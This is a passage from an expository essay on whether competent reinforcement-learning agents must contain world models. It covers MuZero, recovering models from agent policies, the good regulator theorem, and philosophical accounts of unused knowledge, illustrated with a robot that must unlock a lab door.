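where the policy π supplies the action A and the model supplies the reward r and the next state S′. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions v if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

Suppose our robot's model wrongly predicts that going to the store with the door unlocked makes the robot drop its key. For the goal of entering the lab, this model is as good as the true one, since the robot doesn't need the key when the door is unlocked. If we add a function that gives a higher value to states in which the robot holds the key, the false model is no longer as good as the true one.

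Grimm and colleagues show how quickly such additions narrow the choice of model. Our robot's transition function has 660 free numbers, because each of the 60 combinations of state and action has 12 probabilities that must add up to 1. With five policies, each always choosing a different one of the five actions, and k linearly independent functions, at most 720 − 60k numbers remain free, so 12 functions leave only the true model. With fewer goals, a simpler model may serve just as well. Grimm and colleagues also prove that if a model is too small to represent the whole world, fitting it to observed transitions can miss a version that would have predicted every relevant value exactly.

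The best-known system of this kind is MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). It has three learned parts:

- One network encodes what the agent observes as a list of numbers, the latent state.
- Another takes a latent state and an action and predicts the reward and the next latent state.
- A third estimates, from any latent state, which actions are promising and how much reward will follow.

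MuZero uses these parts to search through possible sequences of actions before each move. In training, it runs the model along a sequence of actions the agent actually took and corrects three predictions at each step: the reward, the value, and how often the search chose each action. It never has to predict the next observation, so the latent state can leave out anything that doesn't affect these quantities.

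If we trained our robot in this way to enter the lab, with the task ending there, its model could reduce the 12 states to seven. All four lab states could share one description. When the door was unlocked, the two hall states, with and without the key, could share another, and the two store states a third. The smaller model would still predict the reward for any sequence of actions. It would be no use for the goal of holding the key, because once the door was unlocked it would no longer represent where the key was.

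*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how far such a model can support planning, using agents trained to balance a pole on a cart, land a simulated spacecraft and play the Atari game Breakout. The models predicted rewards well a step or two ahead, but errors grew over longer sequences of actions, even for the agents' own behaviour. The errors were larger still for sequences the agents were unlikely to choose.

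He and colleagues then removed the learned preferences that guide MuZero's search towards promising actions. To isolate the model's contribution, they also replaced the learned values at the end of each search with the results of random play. Search still partly worked for the pole, but much less well than with the true rules. It failed completely for the spacecraft and Breakout. The preferences normally keep the search among actions for which the model is fairly accurate, so MuZero's success doesn't show that its model would be adequate by itself. The researchers suspect that the model helps mainly by giving the system a better way to represent policies and values.

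### Compiling knowledge in advance

Stuart Russell gave a general account of such conversions in *Execution Architectures and Compilation* (1989), before most of these systems existed. He classified an agent's knowledge by how directly it bears on action, from fully declarative to fully compiled. Declarative knowledge describes the world, and the agent must combine it with other knowledge to reach a decision. Compilation turns it into forms that produce nearly the same behaviour faster. Russell proposed that an agent that could learn, use and convert all these forms might be more competent, efficient and flexible at once.

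Furcy (1999) summarises a later version of this scheme, from a 1991 book by Russell and Eric Wefald. At one extreme, an agent combines several types of knowledge and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. At the other, it has rules whose conditions it can match directly to its sensor readings.

Some compilation stays within one type of knowledge. Our robot could merge "go to store", "take key" and "go to hall" into a single operator for fetching the key. Its condition would be that the robot is in the hall without the key, and its consequence that the robot has the key. This operator is still a prediction that holds for any goal, and it saves two steps of search. Deriving the rule "if in the hall with the key and the door is locked, unlock it" is a different kind of compilation, because the rule builds in the goal and drops the consequence.

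Compilation can also be approximate. Detailed conditions take up storage and take time to check, so the robot might adopt the rule "if in the hall with the key, unlock" without checking whether the door is locked. This would waste an action whenever a colleague had already unlocked it. In the scheme that Furcy summarises, quick rules like this are defaults, which more precise rules can override if there is time.

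Some knowledge gets much bigger when compiled. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) gives an example in which the state is a row of n switches, each action flips two of them, and the agent gets a reward only when all are off. The effect of each action is easy to state however many switches there are. But computing the value function requires checking whether the number of switches that are on is even, because the agent can reach the reward only if it is. A circuit with a fixed number of layers must be exponentially large to do this.

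This result applies only to fast lookup, since a circuit with more layers can do the check with few gates. Compiled rules also do well in this example, because turning off any two switches that are on is a good policy. However, the same researchers found a similar pattern in simulated robots, where neural networks consistently approximated the transitions and rewards more accurately than the values.

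Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, construct worlds in which the policy is hard to represent too. In one family, each world encodes a 3-SAT logic puzzle. A small, shallow circuit can represent what the actions do, but computing the best action is NP-complete, so a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for a large class of other problems. In another family, the policy is easy to represent and only the value function is hard.

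Feng and Zhong conclude that, of models, policies and value functions, models may be the easiest to represent and value functions the hardest. But they designed these worlds to show the differences, and other worlds reverse the order. For example, if one action is always best, the policy is a single line no matter how hard the world is to predict.

### Whether the dispute survives conversion

With a reliable lock, the locked-lab robot could store any of the following:

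| Stored form | Entries | What the robot could not recover from it |
|---|---|---|
| STRIPS operators | 5 | nothing |
| One-step values for every goal | 720 | nothing |
| Successor representation of the lab policy | 144 | the results of 48 combinations of state and action |
| Smallest model for predicting the lab reward | 35 | where the key is once the door is unlocked |
| Q-values for the lab goal | 60 | which of several equally distant states an action leads to |
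| Lab policy | 12 | what any action does |

The operators and the one-step values contain the same facts about the lock, the key and the door. A robot that stores the operators and one that stores the values differ only in how much space they use and how quickly they can find an answer, so it makes little sense to ask which of them really knows how the lock works.

The other conversions work in only one direction. The robot can compute every other form in the table from the operators without touching the door again, but it can't work out what the key does from the lab policy. This is a good reason to store a model if future goals are uncertain. It doesn't show that agents must begin with one, though. A Q-learning agent never had a transition table, so it lost no information by compiling one, and it would have to learn the missing facts from new experience.

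Conversion also leaves open what counts as knowledge. The simulated arm's values contained enough information to pursue a target velocity, but the arm had no procedure for using it until the researchers extracted a model and trained a new policy. On the link account, the arm did not know how to reach that velocity until then. A defender of world models could say that it had the knowledge all along in an inconvenient form. The two sides can disagree about this even if they agree on every number the arm stored and how to convert those numbers.

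## Whether an agent that can reach many goals must contain a world model

A policy for one goal doesn't have to include information about what each action does, as the robot's lab policy shows. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is good at enough goals, its choices must contain this information. Anyone who can query such an agent can work out the transition function to within a small error, without looking inside the agent. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a model and a policy. The theorem covers the remaining case, deriving the model from a policy and its goals.

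### What counts as competence

The theorem covers worlds with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that never change. The agent must observe the whole state and be able to get from any state to any other. Our robot's world doesn't meet the last condition, because the robot can't relock the door or put down the key. So suppose the robot has two more actions, one that locks the door from either side and one that puts the key back in the store. Suppose also that the door has the unreliable lock, which turns eight times in ten.

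The simplest goals specify a set of acceptable states, actions or combinations of the two, and whether one of them must occur now, at the next step or eventually. Several of these goals can form a sequence, and the length of the sequence is the depth of the combined goal, n. A goal can also include alternatives. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is difficult, the robot should look for an engineer, unless engineers are hard to find.

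An agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.5, for example, it must succeed at least 30% of the time at a goal that the best policy would achieve 60% of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random, but assumes nothing else about how it works or was trained.

### Reading the lock's reliability from choices

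Suppose we offer the robot two goals, and it may achieve either. In one, its first action must be "unlock", and it must then try the locked door ten times with the key, relocking the door after each success, and succeed at most k times. In the other, its first action must be "go to hall", and it must then succeed more than k times out of ten. The opening actions have no purpose except to show which goal the robot has picked. Its chances depend on k:

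| k | At most k successes | More than k successes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.11 |

The best robot therefore picks "more than k" for every k up to 7, and "at most k" from 8 onwards. Dividing 8 by the number of attempts gives 0.8, the lock's true reliability. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 might not switch until 9, but it couldn't switch at 7, because "at most 7" is less than half as likely as "more than 7". We need only the robot's first action for each k, so we don't have to observe its attempts at the door. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives the whole transition function. The proof requires competence only at these either-or goals, not at every goal of the same depth.

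The general bound depends on how much luck varies. If P is the true probability, the number of successes in N attempts has an average of NP and a standard deviation of √(NP(1 − P)). By a standard inequality, an agent with failure rate δ must switch within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of the average. N attempts require a goal of depth n = 2N + 1, so the error in the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

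For P = 0.5 and a depth of n = 101, which allows 50 attempts, the error is at most about 0.07 if δ = 0 and 0.10 if δ = 0.5. Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. Even an agent whose chance of success is only 1% of the best possible must reveal P to within 0.07 if it achieves that at a depth of 10,001.

When a result is certain or impossible, the bound is zero, because an agent with any failure rate below 1 never picks an alternative that can't succeed. But when a result is rare, the bound can be larger than its probability. If the lock has a one in 1,000 chance of jamming, the bound at n = 101 and δ = 0 is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability, so an agent can meet the standard while treating the jam as impossible.

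### Agents that look one step ahead

At a depth of 1, the bound gives no information about the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that no method could use the agent's policy to narrow down any of these probabilities, even if the agent is optimal for every goal of the form "be in one of these states at the next step".

The proof uses a world where all actions have the same results. Every choice is then optimal, so any set of choices is compatible with any probabilities of those results. A policy for one-step goals can show that unlocking the door is at least as likely as the other actions to open it, but unlike a one-step value function, it doesn't contain the probability itself. A policy for goals with several steps does contain information about the probabilities, because the agent has to weigh one series of results against another.

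### Recovering a model from simulated agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified procedure, which compares runs of successes with runs of failures, in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Each action in each state had at most five possible results. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering, with ten agents for each amount of training. These are some of the average errors in the recovered probabilities:

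| Goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 0.155 | 0.073 | 0.031 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of the agents. The procedure still worked because they did well on average.

The errors stop falling at a depth of about 200, probably because the remaining error comes from the agents' own imperfect knowledge of the environment. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times. If it estimates a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries, it will be off by about 0.03 on average, which is very close to the error in the table.

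The agents in the experiment were model-based, and the procedure recovered their explicit models from their choices alone. This confirms that the procedure can recover a model that an agent already has, but it is not evidence that agents trained without an explicit model contain one.

### Random choices and hidden states

An agent that is allowed to toss a coin can achieve at least half the best possible chance at any of these either-or goals without knowing anything about the lock. For this reason, Santiago Cifuentes's *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the theorem to agents that choose at random only if their failure rate is below 0.5. The original guarantee for agents with higher failure rates therefore depends on not allowing them to choose at random.

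Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. Suppose we ask the robot to choose between a run of successes with the lock and a single failure. The best robot chooses seven successes over one failure, since 0.8⁷ is about 0.21 and the chance of a failure is 0.2. It does not choose eight, since 0.8⁸ is about 0.17. From these two choices alone, we can infer that the lock's reliability is between 0.797 and 0.812. With two-choice goals like these, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to log n / n, faster than in the original theorem.

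The result still holds when the agent can't observe its whole state, even if every state looks the same to it. If our robot had no working sensors, it could make its opening choice and then act at random. Sooner or later it would happen to be in the hall with the key, in front of a locked door, and try the lock. With no time limit, it would do this as often as the goal requires. Only the opening choice has to be right, and acting at random after that is optimal.

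Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive and notes that the goals depend on only one probability in the world, and that the agent needs only that probability and some arithmetic to choose between them. The agent can achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes adds that if the goals concerned what the agent observes instead of the actual states, an agent that observes nothing useful wouldn't need to know anything about the world. A penalty for taking too long might make the result false, because acting at random would no longer be optimal.

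In all these cases, someone tells the agent its goal, and the model comes from comparing the agent's responses to different goals. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that get no label for their task or environment and must identify it from experience. Any information they have about the particular world they are in must then be in their memory. This is closer to a claim about what is inside the agent, although a memory that contains this information need not be a separate model.

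### Competence comes in pieces

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that, for a large class of agents, no single limit on the failure rate can hold at every goal depth. The result applies to any deterministic policy that depends only on the present state and the goal and is less than optimal at some goal. Suppose the agent's chance of reaching that goal is 99% of the best possible. If a longer goal requires reaching it 69 times, with a return to the starting state in between, the agent's chance falls below half of the best possible, because 0.99⁶⁹ is just under 0.5. With enough repetitions, its failure rate relative to the best possible exceeds any limit below 1.

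This is consistent with the theorem by Richens and colleagues, which fixes a maximum depth. But it means we can't realistically expect an imperfect agent to meet the theorem's conditions at greater and greater depths, which would reveal an increasingly accurate model.

Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time. They ask the agent to choose between exactly r and exactly r + 1 successes in N attempts. If its failure rate on these goals is below 0.5, then

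|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / [2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

For P = 0.5 and 50 attempts, the three bounds compare as follows:

| Failure rate | Original bound | Bound for random choices | Bound for one transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | none | none |

The new bound is much tighter for nearly optimal agents and looser for worse ones. It doesn't shrink to zero as N grows unless δ is zero.

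Lu and colleagues count a transition as mastered if its true probability lies in the range implied by the agent's choices. In a simulated maze with 625 states, they placed a key and a door at transitions that passed this test, and a pen and paper at transitions that failed it. The agent found near-optimal routes to the key and the door. When its task was to write on the paper, it wandered erratically and often got stuck in loops.

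The check works only if one already knows the true probability or has a good estimate of it. A user who wants to learn about the lock by questioning the robot therefore can't use the check to decide whether to trust the answers. Lu and colleagues prove that behaviour alone can't settle the question. If an agent falls short at a set of goals, there is always some false model of the world in which the same behaviour would count as competent. For example, a robot that keeps trying a nearly useless lock behaves just as it should in a world where the lock is good.

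### How much one optimal policy reveals

An agent with a single goal reveals less, but Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate exactly how much. They consider an observer who doesn't know what the actions do and regards every possible transition function as equally likely. If there are n states and m actions, learning which policy is best for some reward gives this observer n log₂ m bits of information about the world. For our robot's original 12 states and five actions, that is 12 × log₂ 5, or about 28 bits.

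The proof relies on symmetry. Any world in which one policy is best can be turned into a world in which a second policy is best by swapping what the actions do wherever the two policies prescribe different ones. Each of the 5¹² (about 244 million) possible policies is therefore best in an equal share of worlds. Learning which one is best leaves about one in 244 million of the possible worlds, which is equivalent to halving them about 28 times.

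Writing the policy down also takes 28 bits, so all of its information is about the world. By comparison, listing the next state for each of the robot's 60 combinations of state and action takes 60 × log₂ 12, or about 215 bits. If results depend on chance, no finite number of bits can specify the probabilities exactly.

The result has several assumptions:

- The agent observes the whole state, and its policy is optimal, deterministic and without memory.
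- The reward depends only on the state and is not the same in every state. It can be discounted, averaged over time or summed over a fixed period.
- The observer's initial beliefs treat all actions alike. They need not be uniform, but someone who already knew what "unlock" was likely to do would learn a different amount.

The 28 bits therefore apply to a typical world of this size, not the robot's actual one. When the robot is in the lab, for example, four of its five actions are equally good because they all leave it there. The proof excludes worlds with such ties because their total probability is zero under a uniform initial belief.

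The 28 bits are available even if the reward covers only one step, as long as the robot might start in any state. This is compatible with the theorem on agents that look one step ahead, because the bits come from comparisons between actions. Learning that unlocking is the best action rules out some worlds, but it doesn't determine how likely unlocking is to succeed.

The 28 bits also depend on the observer knowing that the policy is optimal, so they don't measure what the robot has worked out. Every policy conveys the same number, including the policy of choosing "unlock" in all 12 states. A robot whose controls had jammed on "unlock" would convey 28 bits if that happened to be the best thing to do in its world. Harwood and colleagues explicitly make no claim about the form of any model inside the agent.

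### Good regulators and causal models

The idea that success requires a model is much older than these proofs. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who studied control systems, published the good regulator theorem, according to which every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, such as a thermostat.

Richens and colleagues argue that the theorem shows much less than this. Under strong assumptions, a regulator that keeps the entropy of its environment as low as possible must follow a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby count this policy as the model because it assigns an action to each state. But the policy may assign the same action to every state. For example, if a house were so cold that full power was always the best setting, a heater stuck at full power would count as a model of the house.

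Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, also doubt that the original theorem extends beyond its restricted setting, since researchers have built many artificial creatures that perform tasks with no apparent model. Under their replacement theorem, an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at regulating something as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses. This theorem covers far more systems than the one by Richens and colleagues, but it shows only that such an interpretation is possible. Richens and colleagues recover the actual transition probabilities, which the observer is not free to choose.

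Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a related result about control over a single step. A controller's information about a system limits how much more the controller can reduce the system's entropy than one that acts without any such information.

A theorem that Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 is more closely related to the 2025 theorem. It concerns agents that cope with changes to the world instead of changes of goal. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* explains the theorem, which treats the world as a network of variables connected by cause and effect, including the agent's utility. An intervention changes some of the variables, and the agent responds with a policy for the changed world. To extract a model, one mixes two interventions that call for different decisions and gradually shifts the odds from one to the other. The odds at which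 the agent switches decisions give an equation for the unknown probabilities. With enough equations, one can reconstruct the causes of everything that affects utility. If the agent is only approximately optimal, one can reconstruct part of the network, with an error that grows in proportion to the agent's shortfall from optimal.

The 2024 theorem applies only when the agent's decision affects its utility directly and not through other variables in the network. So it doesn't cover tasks like our robot's, where taking the key matters only because of what it makes possible later. The 2025 theorem covers such tasks.

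Coping with changes to the world also takes more knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose a lamp by the lab door always lights up at the moment the bolt slides back. For ordinary goals, the robot only has to predict that the two happen together. But if somebody removes the lamp, the robot needs to know whether the bolt switches on the lamp or the lamp's circuit moves the bolt. Richens and colleagues point out that the transition function usually doesn't determine which is true.

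One objection in the summary is that the 2024 theorem assumes the agent is told about each intervention, whereas real agents have to notice changes through their senses. One of the theorem's authors replied that adapting to an unannounced change is strictly harder, so any agent that can do it must also have learned the causal model.

### From a recoverable model to knowledge

A capable agent can contain the information in a world model without its knowledge being a world model. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which presents a language model trained to simulate other agents' environments, cites the 2025 theorem as establishing that general-purpose agents need world models, and calls world modelling a crucial missing piece. But if an agent is competent enough for the theorem to apply, it already has the information, even if nobody trained it to predict anything. Richens and colleagues argue that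 the theorem removes a key motivation for model-free methods, because an agent can't avoid learning a model. Their argument is a reason not to choose model-free methods in the hope that the agent will have less to learn, but it doesn't show that those methods fail.

Richens and colleagues don't claim that the agent uses this model, and they decline to draw deeper conclusions about what it knows. Their procedure can underestimate an agent that has an accurate model but plans badly. It can also recover a mistaken model if the agent pursues its goals in a way that would be competent if that model were correct, but this version of the result assumes that the agent has a model.

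A supporter of links can go further and describe an agent that satisfies the proof with nothing but links. This robot stores a table that lists, for each transition and each k from 0 to 49, only the opening action to take when it faces the either-or goal about 50 attempts. After the opening action, it acts at random. By Cifuentes's argument, this robot is optimal at every goal the proof uses. No part of it predicts anything, yet the lock's reliability can be read from the table, at the point where the entries change from "go to hall" to "unlock".

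Anyone who has the transition function can calculate the best action for every goal, so the links can also be recovered from a world model. If the robot's knowledge counted as a model because a model can be recovered from it, a planner's knowledge would count as a set of links for the same reason. Zhu notes that one can view even an action policy as implicitly containing a model of the world, but the word "implicitly" obscures the fact that a model contains a policy in the same sense.

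A defender of world models can reasonably answer that efficient storage matters, although the theorem has no premise about it. The most compact way to store those 50 entries is to keep only the number at which they switch. Dividing that number by 50 gives the estimated transition probability, so a robot that compressed its table of links as far as possible would end up with a table of probabilities. The case for models becomes stronger as the goals become more varied, because the number of possible goals grows extremely fast with depth while the transition function stays the same size.

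The best reply for the link account concerns the goals the theorem uses. Asking the robot to choose between "at most seven successes" and "more than seven" is close to asking it to bet on the lock's reliability, so we should expect good answers to reveal the reliability. Harwood and colleagues find this class of goals unnatural. A robot could be excellent at fetching, delivering and getting into rooms without being able to make such bets, and the theorem wouldn't apply to it.

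The goals can also require particular actions. When our robot is in the hall, "take key" does nothing. Imagine another world where it sends the robot to the store, just as "go to store" does. A policy that never uses "take key" in the hall can be optimal in both worlds for every goal that concerns only states, however deep, so its behaviour would never reveal which world it was in. The theorem avoids this by including goals that require the robot to use "take key" in the hall and end up in a particular place. An agent can therefore have perfect control over the state of the world without a complete world model, but it must know the results of the actions it relies on and know that nothing better is available.

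To do well at many goals that take several steps, an agent must somehow take account of what its useful actions bring about, and a few narrow links aren't enough for that. A supporter of the link account can accept this, because a full link already includes an action's condition and consequence.

### Wentworth's open problem

Proving that capable agents contain a model in a stronger sense would require a theorem about their internal structure. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, calls the search for such a theorem the agent-like structure problem. Suppose a system robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small set of their possible states. The problem is to prove that the system very probably contains a world model and a search process, or to show that no similar claim is true.

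Wentworth wants the search process and the world model to be identifiable parts of the system. The search process should take a description of a problem, return a plan, and interact with the rest of the system in almost no other way. The world model should be a data structure that the search process can query. Wentworth does not accept a demonstration that a system merely behaves as if it had these parts, and cites the good regulator theorem as an example that fails. A solution must also cover worlds with hidden states. The 2025 theorem neither identifies the parts nor covers hidden states, and Cifuentes's extension covers hidden states but still does not identify the parts. The summary of the 2024 theorem similarly criticizes the paper's title for promising a structural result, because the recovered model depends on which variables the observer chooses to ask about, whereas a model inside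 the agent would divide up the world in its own way.

Simple counterexamples tend to fail because the agent must reach its goals robustly. A virus can make people cough on every continent without modelling anything, but it stops succeeding when people become immune, unless it evolves. Natural selection is a harder case because it keeps producing organisms that suit their surroundings even as those surroundings change, yet it is difficult to say where its model or its search process would be.

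Modelling and planning can also be mixed together. A program could start with a rough plan and some random guesses about the world, improve the guesses a little using its evidence, adjust the plan to work better if those guesses are true, then replace the guesses with new ones and repeat. After enough rounds, it could reach much the same plan as a program that first builds the best model it can and then searches, but its memory would never contain a single model that summed up what it had learned. This would take more computation, so a theorem limited to efficient agents might still be true even if one about all agents is false. By Wentworth's standard, a disproof would have to hold for every realistic way of describing agents and their environments, while a proof needs only one.

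## Whether there can be knowledge that no action uses

The proofs about capable agents use an agent's choices to show what it knows, so they can't reveal knowledge that never affects a choice. The link account has a similar problem, because if knowledge is what leads from goals to actions, something that never leads to an action doesn't seem to be knowledge.

In the essay series *The accumulation of knowledge*, Flint (2021) asks how anyone could tell from the physics alone that knowledge is building up in some region of a closed system. He rejects three definitions based on correspondence, then tries one based on action. His counterexample to the action-based definition is a ship that maps a coast accurately but sinks before anyone uses the map.

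### Detecting knowledge through action

The definition is based on the idea that knowledge makes an agent's success depend more closely on how the world is. In Flint's first example, a computer listens for radio signals from a satellite, combines the noisy readings into an estimate of the satellite's position, and then sends it a message, which it has only enough power to do once. Suppose there are ten possible positions and listening always picks out the right one. Before listening, the computer should succeed wherever the satellite is. By the time it is ready to send, it has aimed at one position and would fail if the satellite were in any of the other nine.

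This result is surprising because we usually think of knowledge as making an agent more flexible. Flint thinks it is unavoidable, because an agent can't take an irreversible action without committing itself to some view of how things are. He also imagines someone who grows up in a community that bans technology, moves away, and learns to use a search engine. The person can now find food, housing and health care much more easily, but does worse in any world where search engines give false answers. Those worlds vastly outnumber the ones where the answers are right, and the person benefits only because the actual world happens to be one where they are right.

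To measure this dependence, Flint proposes "kidnapping" the agent. We leave it in one environment, e, for a while, then suddenly move it to another, e′, and compare its performance with how it would have done if it had been in e′ from the start. We can write its knowledge of e as the average, over many environments e′ similar to e, of

V(e′) − V(e → e′)

where V(e′) is its performance after being in e′ all along and V(e → e′) is its performance after the move. Suppose the satellite computer scores 1 if its message arrives and 0 if it doesn't. If we move the satellite just before the computer sends, the difference is 1 − 0 = 1. If we move it before the computer has heard anything, the difference is 1 − 1 = 0.

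Flint applies the test to three go-karts. The first uses a camera to estimate the shape of the turn ahead and plans how to take it. If we swapped a right turn for a left turn just as the kart entered, it would already have begun to steer right, and would take the left turn worse than if it had approached that turn normally. The second kart drives straight until it bumps into a wall, makes a small correction and carries on. The swap makes no difference to it, so by this test it knows nothing about the course. The third drives like the second but saves all its sensor data on a hard drive. Its mutual information with the course is higher than the first kart's, but by the same test it knows no more than the second, which seems right.

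The test has some odd results, though. If a kart drove through a patch of oil on the first course, it would do worse on the second than a kart that had always been on the second, and the test would count the oil on its tyres as knowledge. The test also measures only what an agent has picked up since it arrived. If our locked-lab robot has its five operators fixed in permanent memory, it does no worse after a move to a different building than if it had started there, so it scores zero even though it contains a complete model of its own building.

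### The sunken map

Nobody on Flint's ship steers by the map, and nobody else ever sees it. No action depends on it, so under the test there is no knowledge. But anyone who went aboard would see an accurate map being drawn, and Flint finds it strange to deny that this is knowledge just because nobody later uses it. He concludes that we should be able to recognise knowledge that an agent accumulates and never uses, or else understand why we can't.

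Drawing a map is itself a task, so the example needs some refinement. If we moved the ship to another coast halfway through, the crew would join half of one coast to half of another, making a worse map than if they had been at the second coast throughout. By this test, the crew therefore have knowledge while they are still drawing, and lack it only once the map is complete and no remaining task depends on it. But by the same reasoning, the third kart would have knowledge if we scored it on the completeness of its recording instead of its driving, so the result depends on which tasks we count.

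A comment on Flint's essay points out that we could take the hard drive out of the kart and see that its recordings are accurate, so it seems just as strange to deny that they are knowledge. The commenter suggests that we use the word in two senses. The first covers how much knowledge a thing contains, whether or not any agent has access to it. The second also covers how easily a particular agent could get it out. Flint uses the first sense for the map and the second for the recorder.

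A good definition of knowledge has to cover at least the sunken map, a raw data recorder and a textbook that nobody is reading. Most people would probably say that the map and the textbook contain knowledge, while the recorder contains at best the raw material for it. Flint's test gets only the recorder right, because a finished map and a closed textbook perform no tasks.

### What an agent could do

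In *Knowledge is Freedom*, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant defines an agent as knowing a fact if it could combine any of its available policies into one that depends on the fact, whether or not it ever does.

Suppose the channel into a harbour runs either north or south of an island. Without a map, a ship's crew can carry out "always go north" and "always go south", but not "go whichever way the channel runs". With a map, they can do all three. By this definition they know where the channel is, even if they never enter the harbour.

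John Wentworth makes a similar suggestion in another comment on Flint's essay. A medieval smith, for example, might choose an action for every possible state of the world. Ignorance constrains these choices, as a limited budget would, because a smith who can't tell two kinds of iron apart has to treat them the same way. A piece of paper with a different symbol for each kind removes this constraint, provided the smith can act on the symbols.

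An invented example shows how such knowledge can go unused. Suppose half the batches of iron are soft and half are brittle. Fast forging makes ten good ploughs from a soft batch and two from a brittle one, while slow forging makes four from a soft batch and seven from a brittle one. Without the paper, the smith does best by always forging fast, which gives an average of six good ploughs per batch. With the paper, the smith can forge soft batches fast and brittle ones slowly, which raises the average to 8.5. Now suppose the smith makes only horseshoes, for which slow forging is always best. The paper is then worth nothing, though the smith could still use it to treat the two kinds of iron differently.

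Both approaches attribute knowledge to agents, but the map, the recorder and the textbook are objects. If we treated an object as an agent with only one possible action, it would know everything under Garrabrant's definition. A comment on Garrabrant's post suggests also requiring the agent to have a policy that responds differently to different values of the fact. Objects would then know nothing.

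Garrabrant's account of partial knowledge is more helpful here. An agent may have to take some action or spend time thinking before it can get a fact. A salvage team that could dive for the map has partial knowledge of the coast, and so does a student who could open a textbook about it. Someone with only the recorder would have to reconstruct the coast from raw data, which might take months, but diving to a wreck might take even more effort. To rank the map above the recorder, we have to ignore the effort of reaching the object and count only the work that remains once we have it.

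The definition also has a flaw when thinking time is limited. Suppose the crew have time before the tide turns to work out either how deep the channel is or which way the current runs, but not both. They could make their course depend on either one. But they could not follow the policy "if the channel is deep, let the current decide", which requires knowing both, so by the definition they don't know the depth. A crew that could work out only the depth would count as knowing it, despite having fewer options.

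The definition depends on the word "could", which Garrabrant admits he is confused by and which is as puzzling as free will. The sunken map shows the problem, because whether anyone could have used it depends on how much of the situation we are willing to change.

### A possible reader

The philosopher Karl Popper (1968), in *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, attributes knowledge to objects such as books. He distinguishes subjective knowledge, which consists of dispositions to act, from objective knowledge, which consists of theories, problems and arguments. If a computer prints books of logarithms and nobody ever looks at many of the figures, Popper holds that each figure still contains objective knowledge, because somebody could in principle decipher it. He compares this to a bird's nest, which is a nest even if no bird ever lives in it.

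To show that such knowledge matters, he asks us to imagine losing all our machines and everything we have learned. If the libraries survived, along with our ability to learn from them, civilisation could eventually recover. If the libraries were lost too, recovery would take many millennia.

Popper's view counts the map and the textbook as knowledge, as expected, but it seems to count the recorder's contents too. If an unread figure in a table counts, it is hard to see why an unread sensor reading shouldn't. Even Flint's rock might count, since a clever enough reader could decipher it. Popper also counts false theories as objective knowledge, so a map with every reef in the wrong place would qualify. He says it is of no interest whether he is entitled to use the word "knowledge" for all this, which makes his view harder to refute but less useful for settling what knowledge is.

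We could instead consider only the readers who are actually around. According to another comment on Flint's essay, we think the mapmaking ship has knowledge because we expect other agents to be able to read maps. If so, to predict which objects people will credit with knowledge, we would need to know who might read them as well as how their atoms are arranged.

A further comment tries to make this precise. An object contains knowledge about the coast, accessible to a given helmsman, to the extent that the helmsman could make his or her behaviour depend on the coast by looking only at the object. The comment also sets out what it takes to use this knowledge. Suppose the helmsman wants to reach a village by nightfall, and we consider 100 combinations of wind and starting point:

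| What the helmsman can see | Combinations in which the ship arrives in time |
|---|---|
| neither map nor coast | 40 |
| map only | 90 |
| coast only | 88 |
| map and coast | 92 |

The helmsman is using the knowledge of the coast in the map if two conditions hold. First, changing the map would change how the helmsman steers. Second, the map helps a lot, and seeing the coast would help a lot without the map but adds little with it.

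An unused map contains knowledge if some small change, such as bringing it on board, would lead the helmsman to use it. The commenter objects that a helmsman on the other side of the world would not use the map even if it were on board, because the helmsman has no goal that requires it. One possible fix is to let the goal vary and hold only the helmsman's skills fixed.

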